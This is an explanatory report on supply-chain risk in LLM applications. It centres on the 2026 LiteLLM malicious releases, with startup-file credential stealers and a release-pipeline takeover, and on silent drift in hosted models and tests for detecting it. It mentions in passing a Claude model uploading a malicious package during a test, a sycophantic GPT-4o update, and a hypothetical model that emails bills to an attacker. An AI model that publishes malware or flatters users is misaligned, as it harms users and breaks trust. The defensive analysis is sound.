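# Third-party components in LLM runtimes: supply-chain risk, version pinning, regression testing and restricted outbound access

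## What an LLM application is built from and how its parts can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies turn one into a product by adding software that finds the right documents, checks who is asking, sends the question to the model and acts on the reply. The running software and services that do this work are the LLM runtime, and third parties make most of it. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "LLM supply chain" for everything such a product draws on: data, code, models, prompts, development tools, and the sites that host them.

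The makers of these parts keep changing them after the product is in use. Most changes are harmless or welcome, but some alter security-critical behaviour, such as refusing a request, checking access, keeping customers' data apart or guarding a key.

### One request through a support assistant

For example, a company might sell billing software to other businesses and run a support assistant for them, written in Python. Its customers include a bakery chain and a law firm. An employee of the bakery chain asks the assistant, "Why was our June bill higher than usual, and can you email me a copy?"

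The question first reaches code that the company's own programmers wrote. This code checks the employee's login to confirm that she works for the bakery. Only the company decides when this code changes.

The code then searches a vector store, a database that finds text by meaning instead of by exact words. A small model, which the company downloaded as a file from a public site, converts every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The store returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. It holds every customer's documents, including the bakery's and the law firm's, and a filter on each search limits the results to the bakery's. If the filter failed, the search could return other customers' documents. The store's maker controls the next version of the store, and whoever published the model file controls the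 next version of that file.

Next, the assistant combines the question and the retrieved passages into a prompt and passes it to a gateway, which is software that a deployer runs to send requests to several model providers. The gateway usually holds a key for each provider, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, offers one interface to more than 100 providers. It comes as a server that many applications can share and as a library for a single Python application. The assistant uses the library, whose maintainers control its next version. The library runs inside the assistant's process with the same permissions as the company's code, so it can read whatever that code can, including the provider keys, the database password and the bakery's documents.

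LiteLLM's server form puts even more in one place. Its *Production rollout* guide has the operator set up a master key, encrypted credentials for the model providers, a database of users' keys, and connections to outside tools.

The gateway sends the prompt over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The company specifies a model name and gets text back. The provider controls everything behind that name, including whether to replace the model. The model receives all the text in the prompt. It has none of the company's keys, but its reply affects what the assistant does next, because the assistant's code lets the model request actions.

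In this case the reply contains an explanation of the June bill and a request, in a fixed format, to email a copy. The assistant passes the request to a plugin, which holds the password to the company's mail account and can send any text to any address in the company's name. An outside developer wrote the plugin and controls its next version.

The bakery employee gets her answer and her email a few seconds later. Five outside parties contributed to them: the makers of the vector store, the downloaded model file, the gateway, the hosted model and the plugin. This count excludes the makers of the parts that those components use.

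### Packages, versions and images

Programmers share code in packages. A package is an archive file of code with a name and a version number, and each numbered version is a release. A registry is a public site that stores packages for download. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI, the default registry for Python, as open to all Python developers for both downloading and publishing packages. The equivalent for JavaScript, the language of the chat window in the employee's browser, is npm. Requesting a package by name alone usually gets the newest release. npm's *About packages and modules* explains that a name without a version refers to the version tagged "latest".

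A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to run. The company's programmers chose the gateway library, so it is a direct dependency. The installer also fetches the packages that the gateway library needs. These are transitive dependencies, which nobody at the company chose and perhaps nobody there knows about.

Dependency chains can get long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models and small applications. The developers had listed 6,089 library versions directly, and those libraries depended on another 2,773. Nearly half of the dependency chains were seven levels deep, and the deepest reached fifteen.

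Version numbers are meant to indicate what kind of change a release contains. They commonly have three parts, as in 2.4.1. npm recommends raising the last part for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that leaves existing uses working, and the first part for a change that breaks them. The publisher chooses the number, so it can be wrong if the publisher misjudges the change, and an attacker using a stolen account can assign any number to any code.

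Developers rely on the convention when they write version ranges. A range specifies which releases of a dependency are acceptable, such as "1.80 or later" or "1.80 or later but below 2.0". When several releases fit, the installer should prefer the latest, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*. The same instruction can therefore install different code on different days. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had ranges that allowed the malicious releases of March 2026. The largest group, 1,388 packages, set only a minimum version.

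Published packages leave their dependency versions open on purpose. The Python Packaging User Guide strongly discourages them from requiring one exact version of a dependency, because that makes security fixes much harder to deploy. It reserves exact versions for applications that need repeatable installations. The company running the application therefore has to pin the versions itself. If it installs without a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, it may receive new code every time, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns.

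The company deploys the finished assistant to its servers as a container image. Docker's *What is an image?* defines this as a standardized package of all the files, programs, libraries and settings that a container (an isolated running process) needs. An image for a Python web application includes Python itself, the application's code and all its dependencies. Nobody can modify an image after its creation, but this doesn't fully prevent unwanted change, because people usually fetch images by name and tag, and a publisher can attach the tag "latest" to a new image at any time. LiteLLM's own guide advises operators to require an exact version or image fingerprint, yet its sample configuration for the container manager Kubernetes requests the image tagged "latest" and tells Kubernetes to check for a new one at every start.

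### Four ways a part can change what the assistant protects

**A malicious release.** An attacker gains the ability to publish under a trusted name and adds harmful code to the package. Suppose the company rebuilds its assistant when the newest gateway release is malicious. The new code copies the provider keys to the attacker's server but otherwise works normally, so the bakery still gets its answers. Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, but in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, PyPI found it in an established package that people were already using. Jensen and Wang (2026) reconstruct a second attack that October in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. It sent a malicious version through the project's official release process to both PyPI and the container registries.

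**A vulnerability in an honest release.** The code stays the same, but people learn of a flaw in it. Suppose the assistant uses an image library to read screenshots that customers attach. Researchers announce that a specially crafted picture crashes the library, and anyone who reads the announcement can then take the assistant offline. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source LLM projects and found that flaws that let an attacker take a service offline were the most common type.

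Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications they studied depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. That figure needs some care because nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so many are probably hobby projects. The researchers also matched version numbers against public databases, which shows that a flawed library is present but not whether the application ever runs the flawed part. It may be more useful to know that 1,152 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities already had a fixed version. Some of the other 77 will never get one, since maintainers can abandon their projects, a risk that Huang and colleagues list under "volatile contributors".

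**An intended upgrade can have side effects.** The vector store's maker publishes a better version of its search library in good faith, but renames the setting that filters results by customer. The new version ignores settings it does not recognize. The assistant's code still passes the old name, no error appears, and the bakery's next search also covers the law firm's contracts. This example is invented, but mix-ups between customers do happen. Ma and colleagues describe a new user of HuggingChat, a public chatbot, who found four conversations in their new account that were not theirs. It is unclear whether these came from other users or were leftover test data.

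**A provider's change behind an unchanged name.** The company has instructed the hosted model never to email documents to an address outside the customer's own business, and for months the model has refused such requests. Then the provider puts a revised model behind the same name, while nothing on the company's servers changes. The revised model complies with requests more readily, and when someone using a bakery's stolen login asks for the bills to go to a private address, it agrees. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that silent changes behind commercial model services produce different outputs over time.

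These problems call for different defences, and a defence against one can make another worse. The company can refuse a malicious release or a badly designed upgrade, because both arrive as a new version. But refusing new versions doesn't fix a flaw in the version already running, and it prolongs the danger from that flaw. The company also can't refuse a change that a provider makes silently.

### Why an LLM application is harder to check than ordinary software

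With ordinary software, a programmer can check whether something changed by running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing the results. With an LLM, a difference doesn't prove that something changed, because the model may give different results on the same input even when nothing has changed.

Some of the variation in a model's output is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a temperature of zero should always select the most likely token, so in theory the output should be the same every time.

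In practice, LLMs often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chips that run LLMs do many sums in parallel, and the order can depend on circumstances such as how many requests they are processing together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) treats this as a separate layer of variation, beneath the deliberate randomness in how the model picks words. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of distinct outputs when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero. It was about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 0.09 for the open model llama3.1-8b. Slight changes to the prompts raised the shares to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.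 Different wording need not mean different behaviour, and when prompts were repeated exactly, the answers shared most of their words.

How much this matters for protection depends on how strongly the model favours one response. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of chip and numbers of simultaneous requests. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. If the same holds for refusals, a model that is almost certain to refuse will keep refusing, and the unstable cases will be the borderline ones, which attackers look for.

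Averages can hide variation between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Someone measuring general quality can ignore that variation, but someone checking whether the assistant ever emails a bill to a stranger can't, because a safeguard that fails one time in twenty will pass a single test 95% of the time.

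The other difficulty is that some safeguards are learned behaviour. The filter that keeps the bakery's documents apart from the law firm's is code, so a programmer can read the lines that changed between two versions. The model's refusal to email an outside address comes from an instruction in the prompt and from its training, and what it learned in training is stored in billions of numbers that the provider does not share. The company should add a check in code that compares the address with the customer's records. Such a check is hard to write for other judgements, such as whether a message is an attempt to manipulate the assistant, and for those the company has to rely on the model.

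Even listing the parts becomes harder. Huang and colleagues distinguish explicit relations, which appear in source code, configuration files or documentation, from implicit ones, such as the influence of training data on a model, which no file records. When Ma and colleagues assembled their collection, they could read the libraries from the applications' requirements files, but only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications identified the models they used, and only 308 mentioned a dataset. Similarly, the support assistant's files give the exact version of the gateway library but only a name for the hosted model.

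## Libraries: how a malicious release reaches a running application

Whoever publishes the next version of a library can run code inside every application that installs it. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway library in the support assistant, twice in 2026. In March they stole a key that let them upload files to PyPI. LiteLLM's maintainers then rebuilt the release process, but in October an attacker took control of the new one.

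### March 24: a stolen publishing key

LiteLLM's developers, like most software teams, publish releases through a build pipeline. This is a series of automated steps, run on rented computers, that test the code, scan it for known flaws, bundle it into a package and upload it to the registries. To upload to PyPI, the pipeline needs a token, a secret string that proves the package comes from the project.

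LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish an altered Trivy, version 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags that other projects use to call Trivy's ready-made build step. A project that called one of those tags would have fetched the attackers' code at its next run, even if it had used the same tag for months.

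Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how an altered version of the Trivy scanner led to a compromised release of the LiteLLM gateway. Their pipeline did not pin Trivy, so it installed the altered version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. These included long-lived tokens for PyPI and the container registries, which the attackers could copy and use later from their own computers.

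At 10:39 UTC on March 24, TeamPCP used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both uploads went directly to PyPI, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. A user who read the source before upgrading would have found nothing wrong, because PyPI distributes a packaged file that need not match the public source.

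The two versions differed in what triggered the malicious code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in `proxy_server.py`, a file belonging to the gateway server. That code runs only when a program loads the file, so an application that used LiteLLM only as a library could have installed 1.82.7 without triggering it. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code plus a startup file, which Python runs automatically. The code looked for environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, often including passwords), cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers.

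A bug in the startup file exposed the attack. Every new Python process ran the file, which started more Python processes that ran it again. At 11:48 this crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the malware. At 12:44 the attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public discussion of the problem with automated spam and using maintainers' stolen accounts to close it as "not planned". Anyone who then checked the project's page could have concluded that the maintainers had dismissed the report.

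LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI runs the registry and because LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended before FutureSearch noticed anything.

The build for LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions, so the image's users did not receive the malicious release. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were affected because agent frameworks and tool servers often depend on it. Where these accepted any recent version, their users could receive the malicious one as a transitive dependency.

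The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm, then to KICS, another scanner, and LiteLLM. Two malicious versions of `telnyx`, another PyPI package, appeared on March 27. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing keys from the machines of developers who install one package and use those keys to alter the next. The cycle continues as long as each theft produces more keys.

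### October 21: malware from the official pipeline

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository, replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials and began signing its container images. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) reports that these defences were all in place when the second attack came. They made publishing credentials harder to steal and misuse, but offered much less protection against someone with permission to change the pipeline.

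Jensen and Wang trace the October attack to a mistake on May 27, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal platform on which AI agents propose code changes. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it before the team overwrote the file could still use it.

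The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. The platform held one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and carried all the owner's rights, although the team could have created a separate account with few rights for the agents. On October 10 the attacker entered the platform with the master key from May and copied this token. GitHub treats such a token as proof of a completed login, so it did not ask for a second factor, such as a code from a phone, even for sensitive actions that normally require an owner to confirm their identity again. From then on the attacker controlled every repository the company had.

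The attacker spent the next eleven days preparing. They added code to little-watched branches of internal repositories to make the build system expose its secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker used other secrets to get into several internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to model providers. On October 13 somebody registered `litellm.dev`, a domain easily mistaken for the project's real one, `litellm.ai`.

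Next, the attacker needed the release pipeline to build the wrong code. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the attacker pointed the pipeline at a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker first tried to do this discreetly by proposing a change and getting it approved, but very few people could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and made the change directly.

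The attacker also had to get the release approved. Normally an authorized engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

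Jensen and Wang note that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attacker preferred the engineers' accounts because switching off another safeguard would have left more conspicuous traces in the logs. If so, the office device might have given the team a better chance of noticing the attack, but it would not have made the attack impossible. The unrevoked key and the decision to give an experimental tool the owner's token mattered more than the relaxed rule.

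According to LiteLLM's incident reports, the pipeline then "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the package. The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and in the public container registries about seven minutes later.

Unlike the March attack, this one reached users of the container images. The attacker's images carried the tag `v1.107.0` and three general tags, including "latest". A server configured to pull the newest image at every start, as in LiteLLM's own sample configuration, would have received the malware after an ordinary restart. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23, but the last images stayed up until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry. Customers who used LiteLLM's private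 registry were unaffected.

The public source on GitHub was again clean. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared it with the source archive on PyPI and found one suspicious line, which made the packaging tool include the contents of a folder named `cook`. The folder was not in the archive. It existed only while the pipeline was building the ready-to-install packages, and its contents ended up in all seven of them, for Windows, macOS and Linux. Someone reviewing the source archive would have had to suspect a problem from that line alone, without seeing the code it brought in.

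LiteLLM found parts of its early account of the break-in to be wrong or incomplete and replaced it with Jensen and Wang's. News reports from the first days give the earlier explanation. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports the company's belief at the time that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of a gateway it had left open to the internet.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

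Code in a Python library usually doesn't run until a program imports, or loads, the library, which limits many attacks. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official library of the AI company Mistral. The malicious code in Mistral's library ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it does so directly rather than through that library, so the attack did not affect it.

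The LiteLLM attackers got around this limit with an ordinary Python feature. When Python starts, it processes files ending in `.pth` in `site-packages`, the folder where the installer puts packages. These files normally list more folders where Python should look for code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". At startup, Python also runs a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which administrators can use to adjust a whole Python installation.

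Version 1.107.0 used both. Its 12-byte file `cook.pth` contained only `import cook`, which loaded `cook.py`, a much larger file that searched the machine for credentials. On Linux and macOS, `sitecustomize.py` also started a hidden background program. Once an hour, this program read a server address from a file on GitHub, repeated the search for credentials, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server provided. The GitHub account that held the file no longer exists, so the program can't find its server. But Cornelißen warns that machines that reached the server earlier may already have received more code.

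If the billing company had rebuilt its support assistant at noon UTC on October 21 and received 1.107.0, the malware could have started without a customer asking a question. A Python script that checks every minute whether the assistant is still running would have started it if the script used the same `site-packages` folder. If a programmer had installed the new version on a laptop and then forgotten about it, the next Python program run in that environment would have started the malware.

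Replacing the bad version with pip, Python's standard installer, would have run the malware again. Pip is itself a Python program, so the malicious code starts before pip removes anything. PyTorchKR tells affected users to delete the malicious files first and then reinstall.

A malicious startup file runs if its package is installed, even if the application never uses the package. Companies can often ignore an announced flaw in a library if their application doesn't use the flawed part, but that check doesn't help with a malicious startup file.

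### What the code took, and why gateways attract thieves

Researchers at the security company Upwind examined the October malware, and PyTorchKR lists the places it searched. The secrets it found depended on the machine, because a server that runs the support assistant holds different secrets from a laptop belonging to one of the assistant's programmers.

| What the malware read | What it could find there |
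|---|---|
| Environment variables of every process it had permission to read | On the server: keys for the model providers and the database password |
| The cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a server its temporary login | On the server: whatever rights that server has in the company's cloud account |
| Two tables in the database of a LiteLLM gateway server | The keys for every model provider that the gateway uses |
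| Cloud login files, server login keys and files of settings | Mostly on the laptop: a way into the company's other systems |
| Saved browser passwords and cookies, and the logins of AI coding tools | On the laptop: the programmer's own accounts |

The malware encrypted this data before sending it to `litellm.dev`. It encrypted the data with one key, then encrypted that key with the attacker's public key, so only the attacker, who held the matching private key, could decrypt the data. A company that had recorded all its network traffic could see that data had left but not what it contained. LiteLLM therefore advised anyone who had run the version on a machine with internet access to assume that every password and key the machine could reach had been stolen, and to replace them all.

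Attackers are interested in LiteLLM largely because the database tables on a shared gateway server hold the keys for every provider, so one theft exposes them all. The support assistant uses only the library and has no such database, but it would still have lost its provider keys.

Such keys are easy to turn into money. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on a stolen cloud account and the victim gets the bill. The security company Wiz saw someone testing cloud logins from the October theft the same day to find out which AI models they gave access to. The attacker's search through LiteLLM's internal systems for model providers' keys also fits this motive.

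Attackers can also get into a gateway without a malicious release. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, and 294 of them accepted `sk-1234`, an example administrator key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that this exposed the provider keys and that Wiz also gained access to cloud accounts in its tests. LiteLLM's code worked as intended on those gateways, but their operators had left the example key in place.

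### How far the attacks reached

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in March. Wiz put the October figure at about 49,000. Neither number measures how many machines ran the malware or how many organizations lost anything.

Download counts can overstate the damage. Many build pipelines start each run on an empty machine and download every package again, so one busy company could account for hundreds of downloads. PyTorchKR adds that the October figure includes downloads by mirrors, sites that automatically copy packages from PyPI and never run them. Some of the machines that did run the malware will have held no valuable secrets, and others will have had no way to send secrets out.

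Download counts can also understate how far a malicious release spreads. A company may download a package once, put it in a container image and run that image on fifty servers. The October figure covers only PyPI, so it leaves out everyone who received the malware in one of LiteLLM's own images.

Estimates of the number of victims are even less certain. In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that it had identified more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines "potentially impacted" by the March attack. These figures cover those who could have been affected, a much larger group than those who demonstrably lost data. Some headlines dropped the word "potentially", including SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), although SC Media explains in the article that the figures are reconstructed exposure and need independent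 verification.

Another security company, Hudson Rock, had more direct evidence. According to Markovic, it analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. This is good evidence that the attackers obtained a great deal of data, but weaker evidence about any single company on the list, since a company's domain can appear in the data because one supplier or one employee's laptop had a connection to it.

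Less is known about the October attack. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0, according to Martin. Companies have reasons not to disclose a breach, and many may not know they had one, because restarting a container can erase the evidence. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. Nobody had publicly identified the October attacker when Martin wrote.

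Malicious packages can come from AI models as well as people. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that one of its Claude models had uploaded one to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

### Honest releases with flaws

A company that stayed on an old version of LiteLLM avoided both malicious releases, but it also kept the old version's flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to go back to 1.82.6 or earlier, and on March 30 it offered 1.83.0 as a new clean version. Versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 both had a serious vulnerability that nobody had announced yet.

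In a later *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer describe the flaw as an SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a program puts a user's text into a command without checking it, the user can write text that the database treats as a command. LiteLLM's flaw was in the part of the gateway server that checks a caller's key to decide whether to let the caller in, and it affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. At the March town hall, before the flaw was found, LiteLLM's leaders had said that they had so far found no way to attack the gateway server without logging in.

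An outside researcher reported the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, and the company published a fixed version before it published the warning. This is the usual order, and it gives users a chance to upgrade first. Once the warning is public, attackers can use it to find the flaw in any gateway whose operator has not upgraded.

The same conflict came up again in October. LiteLLM told affected users to go back to 1.106.2. At the same time, it was giving customers of its private registry a release that fixed another vulnerability, which it planned to announce on October 27. PyTorchKR warned users of the public versions to watch for that announcement too. Users who had just downgraded for safety might have had to upgrade again within a week.

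Some accidental bugs expose secrets without any attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that its logs could contain callers' keys in readable form. Companies can add their own guardrails to the gateway to inspect each request, for instance to block personal data. If a guardrail's code returned the full request in its result, the gateway copied all of it, including the caller's key, into its logs. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read those keys. Requests still went through normally, so users had no reason to suspect a problem, and LiteLLM could not establish how long it had existed.

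A measure against this kind of leak later helped cause an outage. When a request to a model provider fails, the gateway retries it and records each attempt. In August a programmer changed one line so that these records passed through a function that hides credentials. The function could not handle a record that referred to the list containing it, and made copies that roughly doubled in size with every retry. In September a customer running version 1.100.0 had a provider that kept failing while the customer's database was unreachable. One of the customer's gateway processes grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system repeatedly shut the gateways down.

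An outage like this affects an application that depends on the gateway in much the same way as an attack that takes the service offline. LiteLLM had fixed the error on September 3, two days before it declared version 1.100.0 stable, but only in the code for the next version, so customers who chose the stable release still got the error.

A library's behaviour can change while its version stays the same. LiteLLM keeps a list of models and their prices on GitHub, which its gateways fetch while they run. On January 27 a developer added a badly formatted entry. Gateways that could not read the updated list silently fell back on the older one in their own package, and users of older versions lost cost tracking for newer models for about 20 minutes.

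In February, reloading the list caused an access control error. Some companies had a rule that let certain users call every Anthropic model. The updated list contained a new Anthropic model, but the part of the gateway that applied the rule still used the old list, so it refused requests the rule should have allowed. The error lasted about three hours and did not give any user extra access. Nobody had installed anything, so a lock file would have shown the same version and hash before and after the reload.

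## Hosted models and relays: changes behind an unchanged name

A lock file can pin every library in the support assistant but not the hosted model that writes the answers, because the company has no copy of the model to hash. Some companies reach the model through a relay, a service that resells or forwards access to models and can read the traffic. The model's provider or the relay can change the answers while the model name in the company's settings stays the same.

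### What a model name fixes

Providers offer aliases and snapshots. An alias, such as `gpt-4o`, is a name that the provider may repoint to another model version. A snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, is a dated name that should keep pointing to the same version.

A company that uses an alias receives updates without asking for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. A company that had tested whether the model refuses to email bills to strangers couldn't have known whether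 its result still applied either.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, according to a summary by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions compared were openly different. The 2023 study is therefore evidence of what can happen to a customer on an alias, not of change within a snapshot.

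A snapshot avoids repointing, but at most it keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Ristea and Mavroudis list other parts of a hosted service that providers update on their own schedules, often under the same public name. The provider may put hidden instructions (a system prompt) ahead of the company's own. It may run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for misuse, and change how strict these programs are. It may save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization). New serving software or different chips can alter how the arithmetic rounds, which may change whether the model refuses a borderline request. The provider also decides which server handles each request, so two customers who use the same name at the same time may reach different configurations.

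A changed system prompt can be enough to cause an incident. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

### How retirement dates force an upgrade

Providers eventually withdraw snapshots, so no company can stay on one forever. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email in which OpenAI told customers that it would shut down a set of older models in 2026 to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model.

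Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for retiring publicly released models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 62 days, from April 14 to June 15, 2026. OpenAI's notice periods have varied. Its *Deprecations* page shows about two months for `codex-mini-latest`, three for `chatgpt-4o-latest` and six for the image model `gpt-image-1-mini`. The snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` will shut down on December 11, 2026, so a company that pinned it on the first day will have had sixteen months before it had to accept a different model.

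Providers handle a model's retirement date differently. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own service fail. Make, an automation platform, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows still using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail. Some aliases stop working too. FlareCanary (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 retire June 15* that `claude-opus-4-0` retires with its snapshot.

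Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, scheduled automatic upgrades instead. Upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments began on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before the model's retirement, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

An error stops the support assistant, so somebody will notice quickly, while an automatic upgrade keeps it running on a model whose refusals the company may not have tested. For a safeguard, the error is usually better, as long as the programmers don't respond to the outage by switching to the first model that works.

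Replacing a retiring snapshot with its alias avoids an outage if the alias keeps working, but it also lets the provider decide when the model next changes. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether switching to the alias was a safe way to move off `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` and which model the alias would point to afterwards.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

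Behaviour can also change without the provider intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025, sometimes by sending requests to misconfigured servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

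Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because the fault was in the systems that served the model. A customer would also have struggled to notice it. Suppose the support assistant had used Sonnet 4, and its programmers had sent test questions at the peak. If the fault struck requests at random, there was an 84% chance that a single question would be unaffected, but only a 3% chance that twenty questions would all be unaffected. If the fault had affected 1% of requests, as it might have at some quieter time, the chance that all twenty would be unaffected would have been 82%.

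Even a request that reached a faulty server would not have been enough to confirm the fault, because the answer might only have been worse than usual, and a model whose answers vary sometimes gives a poor one on a healthy server.

### Comparing samples from two dates

Drift is a change in a hosted model's behaviour while the name stays the same. To detect it, a customer can collect many answers to the same prompts on two dates and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

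For example, the billing company might ask the model 20 times in June to email a bill to an outside address and get 19 refusals, then repeat the test in July and get 14. A permutation test pools all 40 results, randomly splits them into two groups of 20, and records the difference in refusals between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. Here, about 9% of the splits give a difference of five or more, so the drop in refusals is only weak evidence that the model changed.

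That 9% is the p-value. Testers choose a threshold in advance, often 5%, and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below it. With a 5% threshold, they will get a false alarm in about one comparison in twenty even if nothing has changed. A company that tested every day would get about 18 a year.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead of counting refusals. They use 25 prompts, each of which asks the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each of two sources. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. If the two sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source do. The test measures any departure from this:

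*average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples*

The result is close to zero when the models are the same and tends to grow as they diverge. In simulations with open models, Gao and colleagues quantized the model or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. In the median case, the test detected these changes 77.4% of the time. It almost always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

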